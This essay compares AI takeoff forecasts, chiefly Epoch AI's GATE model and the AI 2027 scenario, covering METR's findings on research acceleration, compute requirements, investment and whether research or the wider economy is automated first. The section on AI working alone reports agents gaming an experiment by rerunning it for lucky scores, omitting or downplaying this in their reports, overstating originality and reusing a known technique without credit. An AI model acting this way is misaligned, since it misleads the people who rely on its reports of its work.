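Neither forecaster simply adopts the model's output. Lifland puts the chance of getting from fully automated coding to ASI within three years at 60%, up from the model's 43%, and within one year at 30%, up from 26%. The model leaves out automated chip research and production, and labs with abundant AI labour might move to research that needs less compute. Kokotajlo trusts the model's takeoff forecast less than its forecast of when coding will be automated, and thinks that disputes over how to model takeoff matter more at this stage than evidence about particular parameters.

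### Evidence from AI companies

AI now does part of the research at leading companies, although nobody can yet observe a lab that runs without human researchers. The most direct evidence on whether AI speeds up research comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities. A small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying this question at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed internal data on AI performance, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

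METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, and a twofold speedup puts reality several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

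Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If software research has doubled its pace, that is hard to reconcile with GATE's default law, which would require about 140 times the original research spending. With an exponent of 0.4, doubling the pace takes less than six times the labour, which AI assistance could plausibly supply. The comparison is rough, because one company's progress is not the same as the world's software efficiency, but it favours a model in which AI labour counts as research input.

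Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also treats the speedup as evidence about compute bottlenecks. He argues that a twofold gain from extra labour rules out the strictest version of the bottleneck objection, in which labour is almost useless without more experiments. That would count against Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate. Davidson still thinks compute could become a serious constraint later, which he says was always the most plausible form of the objection. A twofold speedup is also compatible with an elasticity like that of American manufacturing, but a tenfold speedup would be much harder to reconcile with one.

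Davidson also raises the possibility that many algorithmic advances work only at larger scales. If so, a lab with fixed training compute would never find them, however much labour it had. Anthropic's compute was growing throughout the period METR studied, so its progress can't show what would happen if growth stopped. AI 2027's takeoff forecast holds training compute fixed, so this would be a bigger problem for it than for the revised model.

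AI assistance may not be the main cause of the speedup. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, an online thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's pace of progress on an index of many benchmarks also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. AI agents were too weak at the time to have done much of the research. Anthropic's progress did not speed up this way until late 2025, so it may have received the same boost later.

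Epoch AI's analysis gives this reading some support. Progress had sped up on three of its four capability measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. A new training method can raise the pace once without starting a feedback loop. Davidson replies that unexpectedly fast progress should still change people's views. If AI labour contributed less than METR thinks, each unit of research effort must have produced more. But this argument holds only if the method keeps yielding gains, and one fruitful discovery is weak evidence of how fruitful the next will be.

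OpenAI has published a more dramatic trend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. On the paper's logarithmic scale, loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

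This is weaker evidence for a software explosion than the size of the change suggests. Loss falls when a company uses more compute as well as when it finds better algorithms. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated human research at once while it caught up on compute. The change in trend coincides with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as the product of two years of research. gw doesn't claim to know that this is the full explanation, but it accounts for the timing without AI having done any of the research.

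Loss also leaves out much of what makes AI useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, in which AI learns skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet* (2026) reports that two broader measures of capability show no matching break. METR researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use longer answers.

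### What happens when AI works alone

These trends all come from companies where people still direct the research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI could do the whole job by asking agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The published technique is a way for an AI to learn from its own mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper describing it and had no internet access, and each had 3,000 hours of chip time for experiments.

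OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains from lucky reruns. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

Both agents reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol left them out of its report. Both agents also overstated how original their methods were.

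Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training still fell short of the published result. GPT-6 Astra did best, by rebuilding part of the human technique without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried the technique but gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still obstacles.

The test covers a single technique, and Owen and Bye stress that AI has been improving exceptionally fast. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, and notes that most tests of automated research use narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. METR's evidence has the same bias, since much of it comes from tasks with clear answers. AI could therefore double the pace of research at a company and still fail to run a project alone.

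Kokotajlo and Lifland would expect that combination before the SAR, while people still choose the experiments. Their multiplier of 25 requires AI to choose them too. It also requires results that a lab can trust. If 50,000 agents were producing reports at 30 times human speed, even a small share of misleading ones would overwhelm human reviewers.

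## How much compute full automation takes, and whether AI stops at human level

The AI agents that Owen and Bye tested could not yet replace human researchers. In GATE, increasing effective compute overcomes every shortfall of this kind. The training requirement, T, is the amount of effective compute AI needs before it can do all the work that people do. Epoch AI lists T, the FLOP gap and the returns to research among the parameters that matter most to GATE's results.

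### The brain as a yardstick

Epoch AI took its default, T = 10^36.5, from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on transformative AI, which means AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Since nobody could observe how much compute such a system would need, Cotra estimated this by comparison with the human brain and the evolution that produced it, the only known route to general intelligence.

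In GATE, the largest training run at the start of 2025 had used 50 times the roughly 10^24 FLOP that a human brain performs in its first 30 years. It did not produce AI that could do every job, so current algorithms evidently learn far less efficiently than people. With the default T, full automation takes about 3 trillion times as much compute as the brain uses in those 30 years. Estimates based on evolution are higher still, because they include the computation of many generations of animals. Epoch AI allows T to range from 10^33 to 10^41, a factor of 100 million, following the spread in Cotra's report.

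Forecasts of this type have been more accurate than their crudeness might suggest. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec calculated that the part of the brain that handles sight had 1.6 million times more processing power than computer vision systems. At the rate chips were improving, computers would close that gap around 2016, a date Epoch AI considers remarkably accurate. Moravec did less well with general intelligence. In 1988 he predicted that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, and he later changed the date to 2040. AI Futures Project still finds the method's record surprisingly good, mainly because Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used it around 2000 to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s.

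GATE's use of Cotra's figure raises two problems, and correcting them would change T in opposite directions. The first is that Cotra's figure is for transformative AI, which is a lower bar than AI that can do every task. In GATE, world output already grows by more than 20% a year when AI can do about 30% of tasks, and that would surely count as transformative. If Cotra's figure belongs at that earlier point, T should be higher.

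The other problem is that Cotra's estimate assumed 2020 algorithms, while GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025 software. Epoch AI describes no adjustment for the five years in between. At GATE's own rate of 70% a year, software would have become 14 times as efficient, which would lower T to about 10^35.3. Both corrections are small compared with the range of eight orders of magnitude that Epoch AI considers possible.

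### What a lower requirement would change

With T at 10^33, the bottom of the range, the calculation from the default case becomes:

distance from the largest run to T = 33 − 25.7 = 7.3 orders of magnitude

FLOP gap = 0.55 × 7.3 = 4.0 orders of magnitude

threshold = 10^(33 − 4.0) = 10^29 effective FLOP

tasks added by each tenfold increase = 90% ÷ 4.0 = about 22%

The table applies the same steps to the default and to the top of the range. The training runs are 316 times smaller than T and the threshold, because extra compute for running the AI can make up for that much missing training compute.

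| | T = 10^33 | T = 10^36.5 (default) | T = 10^41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP gap, in orders of magnitude | 4.0 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| Training run at which AI begins new tasks | 10^26.5 FLOP | 10^28.1 | 10^30.1 |
| Tasks added by each tenfold increase | 22% | 15% | 11% |
| Training run at which AI can do every task | 10^30.5 FLOP | 10^34 | 10^38.5 |

Lowering T, the compute needed for full automation, from its default to 10^33 brings full automation 3.5 orders of magnitude closer, but brings the first new automation only 1.6 orders of magnitude closer. The FLOP gap between the two is a fixed fraction of the distance to T, so lowering T also narrows the gap and makes automation faster once it begins.

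According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers often keep such figures private, so larger runs may exist. If T is 10^33, Grok 4 is already past the point where new automation starts, and AI trained at that scale could do about 15% of tasks. With the default T, a run would have to be 23 times as large as Grok 4's before AI could do any new tasks.

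Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If it kept growing at that rate after Grok 4, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Two years of software progress at 70% a year would make that equivalent to about 1.4 × 10^28 effective FLOP. At that scale, AI could do 48% of the world's tasks if T were 10^33, but less than 12% if T were at its default value.

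Both figures are hard to believe. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI has taken on a good deal of new work since the start of 2025, when its share in GATE is 10%. But 48% would be nearly half of all paid work, including nursing and construction. A value of T in between would fit better.

A wider FLOP gap would do the same. If T stays at its default and the gap covers 80% of the distance instead of 55%, which Epoch AI also considers plausible, AI could do 39% of tasks at the end of 2026. That is not far from the 48% above, but full automation would still require a run of 10^34 FLOP, about 3,000 times as large as with T at 10^33. The number of tasks AI can do today is therefore weak evidence about T, even if someone could count them.

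If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and software by 70%, the largest run will reach 10^30.5 effective FLOP in about 2029 and 10^34 in about 2033. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and suggests that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer and developers don't add chips faster to compensate. Without that third, training compute would grow about threefold a year, and the dates would be about 2030 and 2035. GATE's own date for the default T, about 2034, fits these projections. With T at 10^41, full automation would come between 2038 and 2041.

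A low T would also make GATE more compatible with a takeoff driven by software. By default, better software alone cannot take AI to full automation on the compute that GATE starts with. With T at 10^33, a training run that used a full year of that compute (10^28 FLOP) would need software to become only about 300 times as efficient, which is below GATE's ceiling of 10,000 times.

### Extrapolating the length of tasks

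AI 2027 argues that AI's own progress is now better evidence than the brain. It relies mainly on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the coding tasks an AI can complete by how long they take skilled people. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

In the revised model, AI Futures Project extends the trend in time horizons to the length at which the forecasters think AI could replace a company's whole coding staff. They then adjust for slower growth in compute and hiring, the help AI gives to its own development, and the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Effective compute still drives progress, as in GATE, but the forecasters use the trend in what AI can do to estimate how much is needed, so they don't have to assume anything about brains.

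The forecast dates depend heavily on the shape of the trend. On an exponential trend, the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The forecasters prefer a curve on which the doublings get faster, because an AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. In AI 2027's original model, the accelerating curve gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder and the exponential one gave September 2028. With Kokotajlo's settings in the revised model, switching to an exponential trend delays the automation of coding by five years, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of about four months seen more recently moves that date up to 2030.

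Nobody knows which horizon would be long enough, either. Kokotajlo wonders whether an 80% horizon of one month would do, or whether AI would need one of 100 years. The second is 1,200 times the first, or about ten doublings. At four months per doubling, going from one to the other takes less than three and a half years, so even this much disagreement about the threshold moves the date fairly little. By comparison, the range that Epoch AI allows for T moves full automation by about a decade in the projection above. This is an advantage of the time-horizon method, though it shrinks if the doublings slow down.

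Kokotajlo calls the METR trend the best single source of evidence but is nervous about relying on it so much. The people timed on the longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those timed on the shorter ones. METR's curve-fitting method can also lower an AI's measured horizon when the AI gets better at some tasks. Building longer tasks and timing people on them costs far more, and Kokotajlo worried at the end of 2025 that METR would more or less give up measuring horizons by 2027. He would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, but no good series of measurements existed.

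The two methods also measure progress towards different things, since time horizons cover only coding and T covers every job in the economy. Someone could expect AI to automate coding by 2030 and still accept GATE's default for everything else. AI Futures Project also forecasts general abilities, but it calls the step from AI research to other cognitive work very rough.

### Nothing above 100%

Changing T moves the end of GATE's capability scale but adds nothing beyond it. AI 2027's last two milestones, the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and ASI, are past that end, so no quantity in GATE corresponds to them. In the AI Futures Project's revised model, the closest thing to full automation is an AI that at least equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the forecasters treat ASI as a separate, higher level. Their model also has a ceiling, at the limits of intelligence,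 but they place it far above the human range.

According to Epoch AI, GATE's planner stops training AI at full automation, but under the model's equations, further training would still help. After a training run of 10^34 FLOP, AI can do every task, but it needs extra compute at runtime for the hardest 38% of them. Larger training runs would reduce the runtime compute needed for those tasks, up to 10^36.5 FLOP, beyond which they bring no further benefit.

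From then on, digital workers can only become more numerous and cheaper. Chips for one worker on the hardest task cost $1 million at the 2025 list price. If chips and software both reached GATE's limits, chips for the same worker would cost a tenth of a cent, but that worker would still do no more in a year than one person.

GATE can represent faster or better AI only as more workers. An AI that drafts contracts 30 times as fast as a lawyer counts as 30 digital workers, and so do 30 copies of an AI that works at a lawyer's speed. This is reasonable for much ordinary work, but it fails when each step depends on the one before, as in a proof, which 30 people can't finish in a thirtieth of the time. It also fails when quality matters more than quantity, as in chess, where 30 average players together can't play as well as a grandmaster.

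### Does the ceiling matter before AI reaches it?

Epoch AI defends leaving superintelligence out of GATE by saying it built the model to study the run-up to full automation. It accepts that some valuable tasks may be beyond any human, and that training would still be useful for them. AI Futures Project likewise notes that Epoch AI does not claim to model the period after full automation well. This omission is therefore not a prediction that AI will stop at human level.

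The defence works only if superhuman ability makes little difference until AI can do everything. Greenblatt disputes that premise in *Comments from Ryan*. He calls some of GATE's assumptions fatal because they are "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance", in either speed or quality. He found even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than his median expectation for takeoff, and suspected that changing the parameters would not fix the problem. He was tentative about this because he had spent only about three hours on the review, skimmed parts of the paper and had trouble with the website.

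GATE's equations support his point about the ceiling. No setting lets AI do more than 100% of tasks or makes a digital worker better than a person. Users can make research spending more productive, which would imitate one effect of brilliant AI researchers, but the gain would apply from the start of the simulation, regardless of how capable AI was.

How much Epoch AI's simplification matters before full automation depends on what the superhuman AI is doing. If AI already supplies plenty of labour for 30% of tasks, making it far better than people at those tasks would add little to GATE's output, because people would still have to do the other 70%. The simplification is therefore defensible for most of the economy.

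Research is different because better results there can affect all other work. An AI that was superhuman only at designing algorithms could reduce the compute needed to automate the remaining tasks. One that was superhuman at engineering might bypass today's chip factories, and Greenblatt mentions nanotechnology as a possible way to do so. Either would change the period before full automation, which is the period Epoch AI recommends using GATE for. Greenblatt's objection is strongest for research, but it depends on AI becoming much better than people at research while it still can't do many ordinary jobs.

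### Cognitive and physical work

An AI could qualify as ASI in AI 2027 and still be unable to do a large part of the work in GATE's economy. AI 2027's milestones cover only cognitive work, such as AI research, while GATE also counts the physical work that many ordinary jobs require.

GATE does not distinguish physical tasks from other tasks. Epoch AI acknowledges that this distinction is probably very important, since AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world and a digital worker may need quite different inputs there. Epoch AI left it out because including it would make the model harder to solve, and because there are no good measurements of the economic value of physical tasks or the economics of robotics.

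A milestone's definition can shift its forecast date by decades. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. The two milestones sound almost the same, so much of the 69-year difference must come from the wording. Forecasts of full automation and superintelligence could easily differ for the same reason.

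To see how much scope could matter in GATE, suppose that a third of all tasks are physical and that these are the hardest to automate. AI would then finish the cognitive tasks once it had automated 67% of all tasks, which takes a training run of about 10^31.8 FLOP at the default settings. Full automation takes 10^34, or 2.2 orders of magnitude more. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software by 70%, as in the projection above, effective compute grows about 8.5-fold a year, and closing that gap takes about two and a half years. Counting back from 2034, human-level AI for cognitive work would arrive around 2031 or 2032, with no change to T.

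Leaving robots out of GATE has the opposite effect on physical tasks, because AI can then do them as soon as it has had enough training. GATE's date of 2034 could therefore be two or three years too late for cognitive work and too early for physical work.

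## Which comes first, automated research or an automated economy?

GATE puts every kind of work on a single scale of difficulty, so it doesn't treat AI research as a special case. World output surges as AI takes over more tasks, and full automation comes last. In AI 2027, OpenBrain automates its own research first and reaches ASI while the wider economy has barely changed, and rapid industrial growth comes afterwards.

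Neither model can be used to determine which is more likely to come first, because each largely assumes an answer. The takeoff forecast doesn't model an economy that could grow before research is automated. In GATE, there is no separate lab that could automate its research before the rest of the economy. Potlogea and Ho note that software in GATE can improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy can also grow absurdly fast, by more than 1,000% a year.

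### How GATE's planner decides what to invest

Each year the planner divides world output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. At the default settings, the aim is to make this sum as large as possible:

welfare = sum over all years of e^(−(0.05 − 0.0025) × t) × (c^(−0.45) − 1) ÷ (−0.45)

Here t is the number of years from the start and c is consumption per person. The 0.05 is the discount rate, which makes later consumption count for less. The 0.0025 is the population growth rate, which partly offsets the discount because more people will be consuming later.

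The rest of the formula makes each extra dollar worth less as people get richer. To someone ten times as rich, an extra dollar is worth 1/28 as much. A planner who expects an AI boom therefore has good reason to consume more now, while people are still relatively poor.

Suppose consumption per person will be ten times as high in ten years. A dollar invested today is then worthwhile only if it returns about $46, because an extra dollar will be worth about 28 times less to people who consume that much more, and ten years of discounting raises the required return by another factor of about 1.6. If consumption per person grew by 2% a year instead, a return of $2.20 would be enough. The planner still invests heavily when the required return is high, because the expected return from automation is enormous.

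Potlogea and Ho explain the return by noting that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, much of which AI would capture under full automation. By that measure, reaching full automation in 2033 instead of 2034 would be worth $50 trillion, or about $32 trillion discounted to 2025. This rough calculation omits output growth beyond today's wages, which would raise the value, and the lower worth of an extra dollar to richer people, which would reduce it.

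By default, the planner also has perfect foresight, so it knows from the start how much compute every task will need and what research will yield. Epoch AI's program sets spending for all years together, typically over 160 years, so the planner can accept decades of costs in return for a certain later gain.

In GATE, a single representative household pays for AI from one world budget and enjoys all the benefits, so nobody has to persuade lenders, beat competitors or earn back the cost from customers. Epoch AI thinks the result may still be a reasonable forecast if the most important markets turn out to be competitive. But without markets, GATE has no wages, interest rates or other prices. Epoch AI would like to add prices, partly because they reflect what investors expect and so could be used to test the model early.

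### Twenty-five trillion dollars

In GATE's default run, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Much of this money would otherwise have gone into conventional capital, according to Epoch AI's launch post.

Potlogea and Ho checked whether two of GATE's add-ons could explain why real investors spend so much less. The R&D wedge, which represents research spillovers, hardly changed GATE's investment figure for 2025, probably because it lowers the return on research but not on chips. Adding investor uncertainty reduced that figure, but only to about 15% of world output.

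Actual spending was far below either figure. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, lists $320 billion in spending plans that large technology companies announced for 2025: $100 billion at Amazon, $80 billion at Microsoft, $75 billion at Google and $65 billion at Meta. By May 2026, when Epoch AI published *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 0.9% of world output. GATE's default figure for 2025 is 25 times even this later amount, and its more cautious figure is about 16 times.

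World output grew by about 3% in 2025, close to its usual rate. GATE's default run gives 23% growth for 2027, more than seven times the 2025 rate. The final figure for 2026 is not yet available.

GATE's default settings therefore don't match how people invest. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons. Investors may expect regulation to block AI's adoption, or governments to tax away unusually high profits. They may not know what it would cost to automate physical work. They may also dislike gambles with unknown odds, assume life will go on as normal, or copy one another. GATE may also have flaws that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho don't know which reason matters most.

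They nevertheless treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm AI might do. This inference is weak because the planner's spending is optimal only if GATE's assumptions are right, and Epoch AI considers many of them highly uncertain. People with their own money at stake have chosen to spend much less, which is also evidence about those assumptions.

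The mismatch is much weaker evidence about whether more compute would let AI do more work. It also doesn't refute GATE's claim that investment comes before the value it creates. AI Futures Project put the revenue of leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, while Dean estimated worldwide spending on AI data centres that year at $400 billion. Some of those data centres serve other purposes, such as Google's and Meta's recommendation systems, but investors were clearly spending ahead of revenue.

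The difference in chips is also much smaller than the difference in spending, because GATE makes rapid expansion so expensive. The $25 trillion would add at most about 545% to the initial stock of compute, while spending 15% of world output on chips would add about 480% and spending $1 trillion would add 216%. A realistic budget would delay automation in GATE, but by much less than one might expect from the 25-fold difference in spending.

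### Most work is not research

Ege Erdil, one of GATE's creators, and Matthew Barnett make the case for the economy being automated first in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), and their argument doesn't depend on an all-knowing planner. They accept that AI used only for research would be very valuable, probably adding at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they expect AI to add more by doing ordinary work.

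They begin with the United States, where output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute about 0.4 percentage points of this to research, half of it private and half public. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

Erdil and Barnett also estimate that employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so AI workers have a far larger market outside research. Even assuming, generously, that research causes all productivity growth, they find that 1% more research spending raises output by about 0.3%, while 1% more labour raises it by 0.6%. Companies are also discouraged from investing in research because some of the benefits go to others.

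These figures show where AI could create the most value, but less valuable work could still be automated first. Erdil and Barnett therefore also consider what abilities AI would need. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judge that AI could do only six of them by abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks is among those six. The others involve handling samples, operating equipment, coordinating with colleagues or keeping a long project on course.

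An AI that could do all this could probably do most ordinary jobs too. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect AI to displace workers across many industries, and public opinion to shift sharply, before AI fully takes over research. They call this a "general automation explosion".

But medical science is a poor guide to AI research. AI researchers run their experiments on computers that an AI can operate, and they have no tissue samples to prepare. The argument about long projects applies better, since the agents that Owen and Bye tested struggled to invent and develop a new training technique. The argument about incentives is also weaker for AI research, because a lab can keep a better algorithm secret and use it to train its own next model.

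Erdil and Barnett recognise that AI research is also special because it could set off a software intelligence explosion. If research effort were the only input, they would consider one about as likely as not. But they think one is unlikely because experiments also need compute, so labs would eventually have to wait for more chips. AI could speed up chip supply too, but only if companies used it throughout the chip industry and probably in much of the wider economy.

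### Why a lab could go first

An AI company can automate its research without robots, because the work is digital. It already owns or rents the chips, and it doesn't have to sell the AI to anyone. Its engineers can start using a new model as soon as they trust it, while other employers may need years to reorganise around one. A few companies do most of this research, so a change inside one of them could matter a lot before most people noticed.

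Automating a lab's research also takes far less AI labour than automating the economy. Dean expects the leading company in early 2027 to use 6% of its compute to run about 300,000 copies of its AI at roughly 20 times human thinking speed. Counting each copy as 20 people gives 6 million workers. That is less than 0.2% of the world's 3.6 billion workers, but more than a thousand times the research staff of a company with a few thousand researchers.

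AI 2027 needs a large increase in chips to get this far. Dean counts compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same processing power. The world's stock grows from 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, and the leading company's share rises to 15–20%. Worldwide spending on AI data centres reaches $1 trillion in 2027, a level that actual spending was already approaching in May 2026.

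Dean doesn't forecast world output, but does forecast that the leading company's revenue will rise from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027, when its compute costs $100 billion. That 2027 revenue is about 0.13% of world output. AI 2027 therefore requires from investors about a twenty-fifth of what GATE's planner spends in 2025, and it doesn't need a boom in the wider economy to pay for the research.

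OpenBrain has to automate some ordinary work to help pay for automating its research. Its revenue overtakes its compute costs in 2026, and Dean expects more of that revenue to come from businesses that use AI as remote workers.

In AI 2027, the company shifts its computing power towards research during 2027. The share used by customers falls from 28% in 2026 to 13% in the last quarter of 2027, while the share used for research experiments rises from 6% to 35%. Customers still end up with about 1.7 times as much compute, because the company's total nearly quadruples. The company also delays the release of its best models. GATE doesn't model individual companies, so it doesn't include these choices.

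Dean's forecasts of chips and spending have held up well so far.

| | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 16 million operating, 20 million sold |
| OpenAI's compute, late 2025 | 1.6 million | 1.7 million |
| Share of OpenAI's compute serving customers, 2025 | 30% | About half |
| Annual AI spending, 2026 | $600 billion | Approaching $1 trillion |

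Epoch AI made the later estimates of world compute, which allow about three months between a chip's sale and its first use. It also estimated OpenAI's compute from the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres. Dean used OpenAI as the example of a leading company, with about 9% of the world's compute in late 2025.

The third row is only mild evidence against AI 2027. Dean expected the customers' share of OpenAI's compute to fall slightly in 2025, but Epoch AI found that it had grown since 2024, so OpenAI was shifting compute towards the economy rather than research. The evidence is mild because Dean expects the main shift towards research to come in 2027, once AI can do much more of that work.

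### What a revenue trend implies

AI Futures Project also considers a forecasting method based on economic data. The revenue of leading AI companies was growing about 4.1-fold a year at the end of 2025. If that growth continued, their revenue would reach $100 trillion a year, close to today's world output, around the end of 2031. The table shows the trend year by year.

| End of year | Annual revenue on the trend | Compared with world output of $110 trillion |
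|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $82 billion | 0.07% |
| 2027 | $340 billion | 0.3% |
| 2028 | $1.4 trillion | 1.3% |
| 2029 | $5.7 trillion | 5% |
| 2030 | $23 trillion | 21% |
| 2031 | $95 trillion | 86% |

The AI Futures Project gives this method some weight but admits it is somewhat silly, because every earlier technology sector that grew this fast eventually levelled off. Revenue also understates AI's effect on the economy if customers gain more than they pay.

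Even so, the trend is a reason to expect automated research first, with or without an intelligence explosion. If a company fully automated its research in 2027 or 2028, AI revenue would still be about 1% of world output or less. Most of the economic change would come in the following three years. The economy would be automated first only if AI spread much faster than the trend implies, or if research were not fully automated until about 2030.

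### How far the two sides have moved

Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed these questions with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, attributed most of the disagreement to the software intelligence explosion. Erdil used the term to mean something like ten years of progress in six months, with a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data. Erdil gave it a 10 to 20% chance of happening within three years, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

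Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. Progress would then probably accelerate greatly, and weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data would soon disappear. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil expects AI in 2027 to control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed.

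Erdil's view has moved closer to Kokotajlo's since 2025. According to the description of an earlier episode, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, another of GATE's creators, expected human-level AI in 2045 or later. They found an intelligence explosion implausible but were convinced that the economy would one day double every year or two. Erdil still considers an explosion unlikely in the next few years, but he puts the chance at up to one in five, which is high enough to plan for.

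In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind partly because of AI's progress in subjects where answers are easy to check. That progress supports an early start to automated research, but it is weaker evidence about work where success is hard to judge.

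Some people think AI might become decisive without first learning ordinary jobs. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, argues that an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could still leave people with very little chance of competing with it. If so, a lab could reach superintelligence before the economy is automated, even if Erdil and Barnett are right that most of AI's economic value lies outside research.

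Lifland gives the wider economy a larger role than his model does. He raises the chance of ASI within three years of fully automated coding from 43% to 60%. Most of that increase comes from transitions that take between one and three years, whose chance rises from 17% to 30%.

His main reason is that the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. These take longer than better software to have an effect, but he thinks a year might be enough for them to make a substantial difference. He expects them to matter most if better research taste alone can't keep progress accelerating.

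This allows for a sequence that neither original model describes. A lab could automate its research, then run short of compute before reaching superintelligence. Automated chip factories and the industries that supply them could then provide the compute it needed to continue. Erdil and Barnett describe a similar solution to a chip shortage, but they expect AI to spread through the economy before it can fully automate research.

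## How much of the gap is structure and how much is parameters

A parameter is a number that users can change without changing a model's equations. Structural differences are differences in the equations, so two people could agree on every number and still get different forecasts. Epoch AI draws this distinction in the GATE paper and warns that trying other parameter values "cannot fully address deeper structural limitations".

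### Sorting the differences

The table sorts the main differences by whether a user of GATE could remove them by changing a number.

| Difference | Could a new number remove it? | Effect of GATE's choice |
|---|---|---|
| AI labour in research | No, research needs only money | Slows AI progress |
| Ability beyond human level | No, AI stops at 100% of tasks | Rules out superintelligence |
| A world planner instead of one lab | No | Brings automation forward, but no lab can automate its research first |
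| Fixed general productivity | No | Lowers output growth, with little effect on AI's dates |
| Training requirement, T | Yes | A higher T delays full automation |
| FLOP gap | Yes | A wider gap makes automation start earlier and proceed more gradually |
| Chip adjustment costs | Yes | Slow the growth of compute |
| Returns to software research | Partly, since users can change the exponents but the input is still money | Slow software progress |
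| Software ceiling | Partly, since 10^8 is the highest setting | Slows software progress |

Some structural differences make GATE faster than AI 2027, and others make it slower. GATE's planner can invest the whole world's output, which speeds up automation. In their forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland say they think that using investment to drive software research makes GATE's takeoff less aggressive but its timelines a bit faster. AI 2027 assumes that OpenBrain's training compute never grows, which slows its takeoff.

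GATE's assumption that general productivity stays fixed hardly affects when AI reaches each level. If better technology doubled world output, the planner could double its spending on chips. But at the rates of expansion in GATE's default run, doubling the spending buys only about 20% more new compute.

### Slowing AI 2027 down

The table shows how AI 2027's dates change when AI's help with research is limited, which is one way to measure how much the forecast depends on that help. The dates are calculated by hand from the forecast's central values. They are rough bounds, and a simulation over the full ranges would give different medians.

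| Progress multiplier | SC to SAR | SAR to SIAR | SIAR to ASI | Total | ASI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 (no help from AI) | 4 years | 19 years | 95 years | 118 years | 2145 |
| Stays at 5 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 19 | 24 | 2050 |
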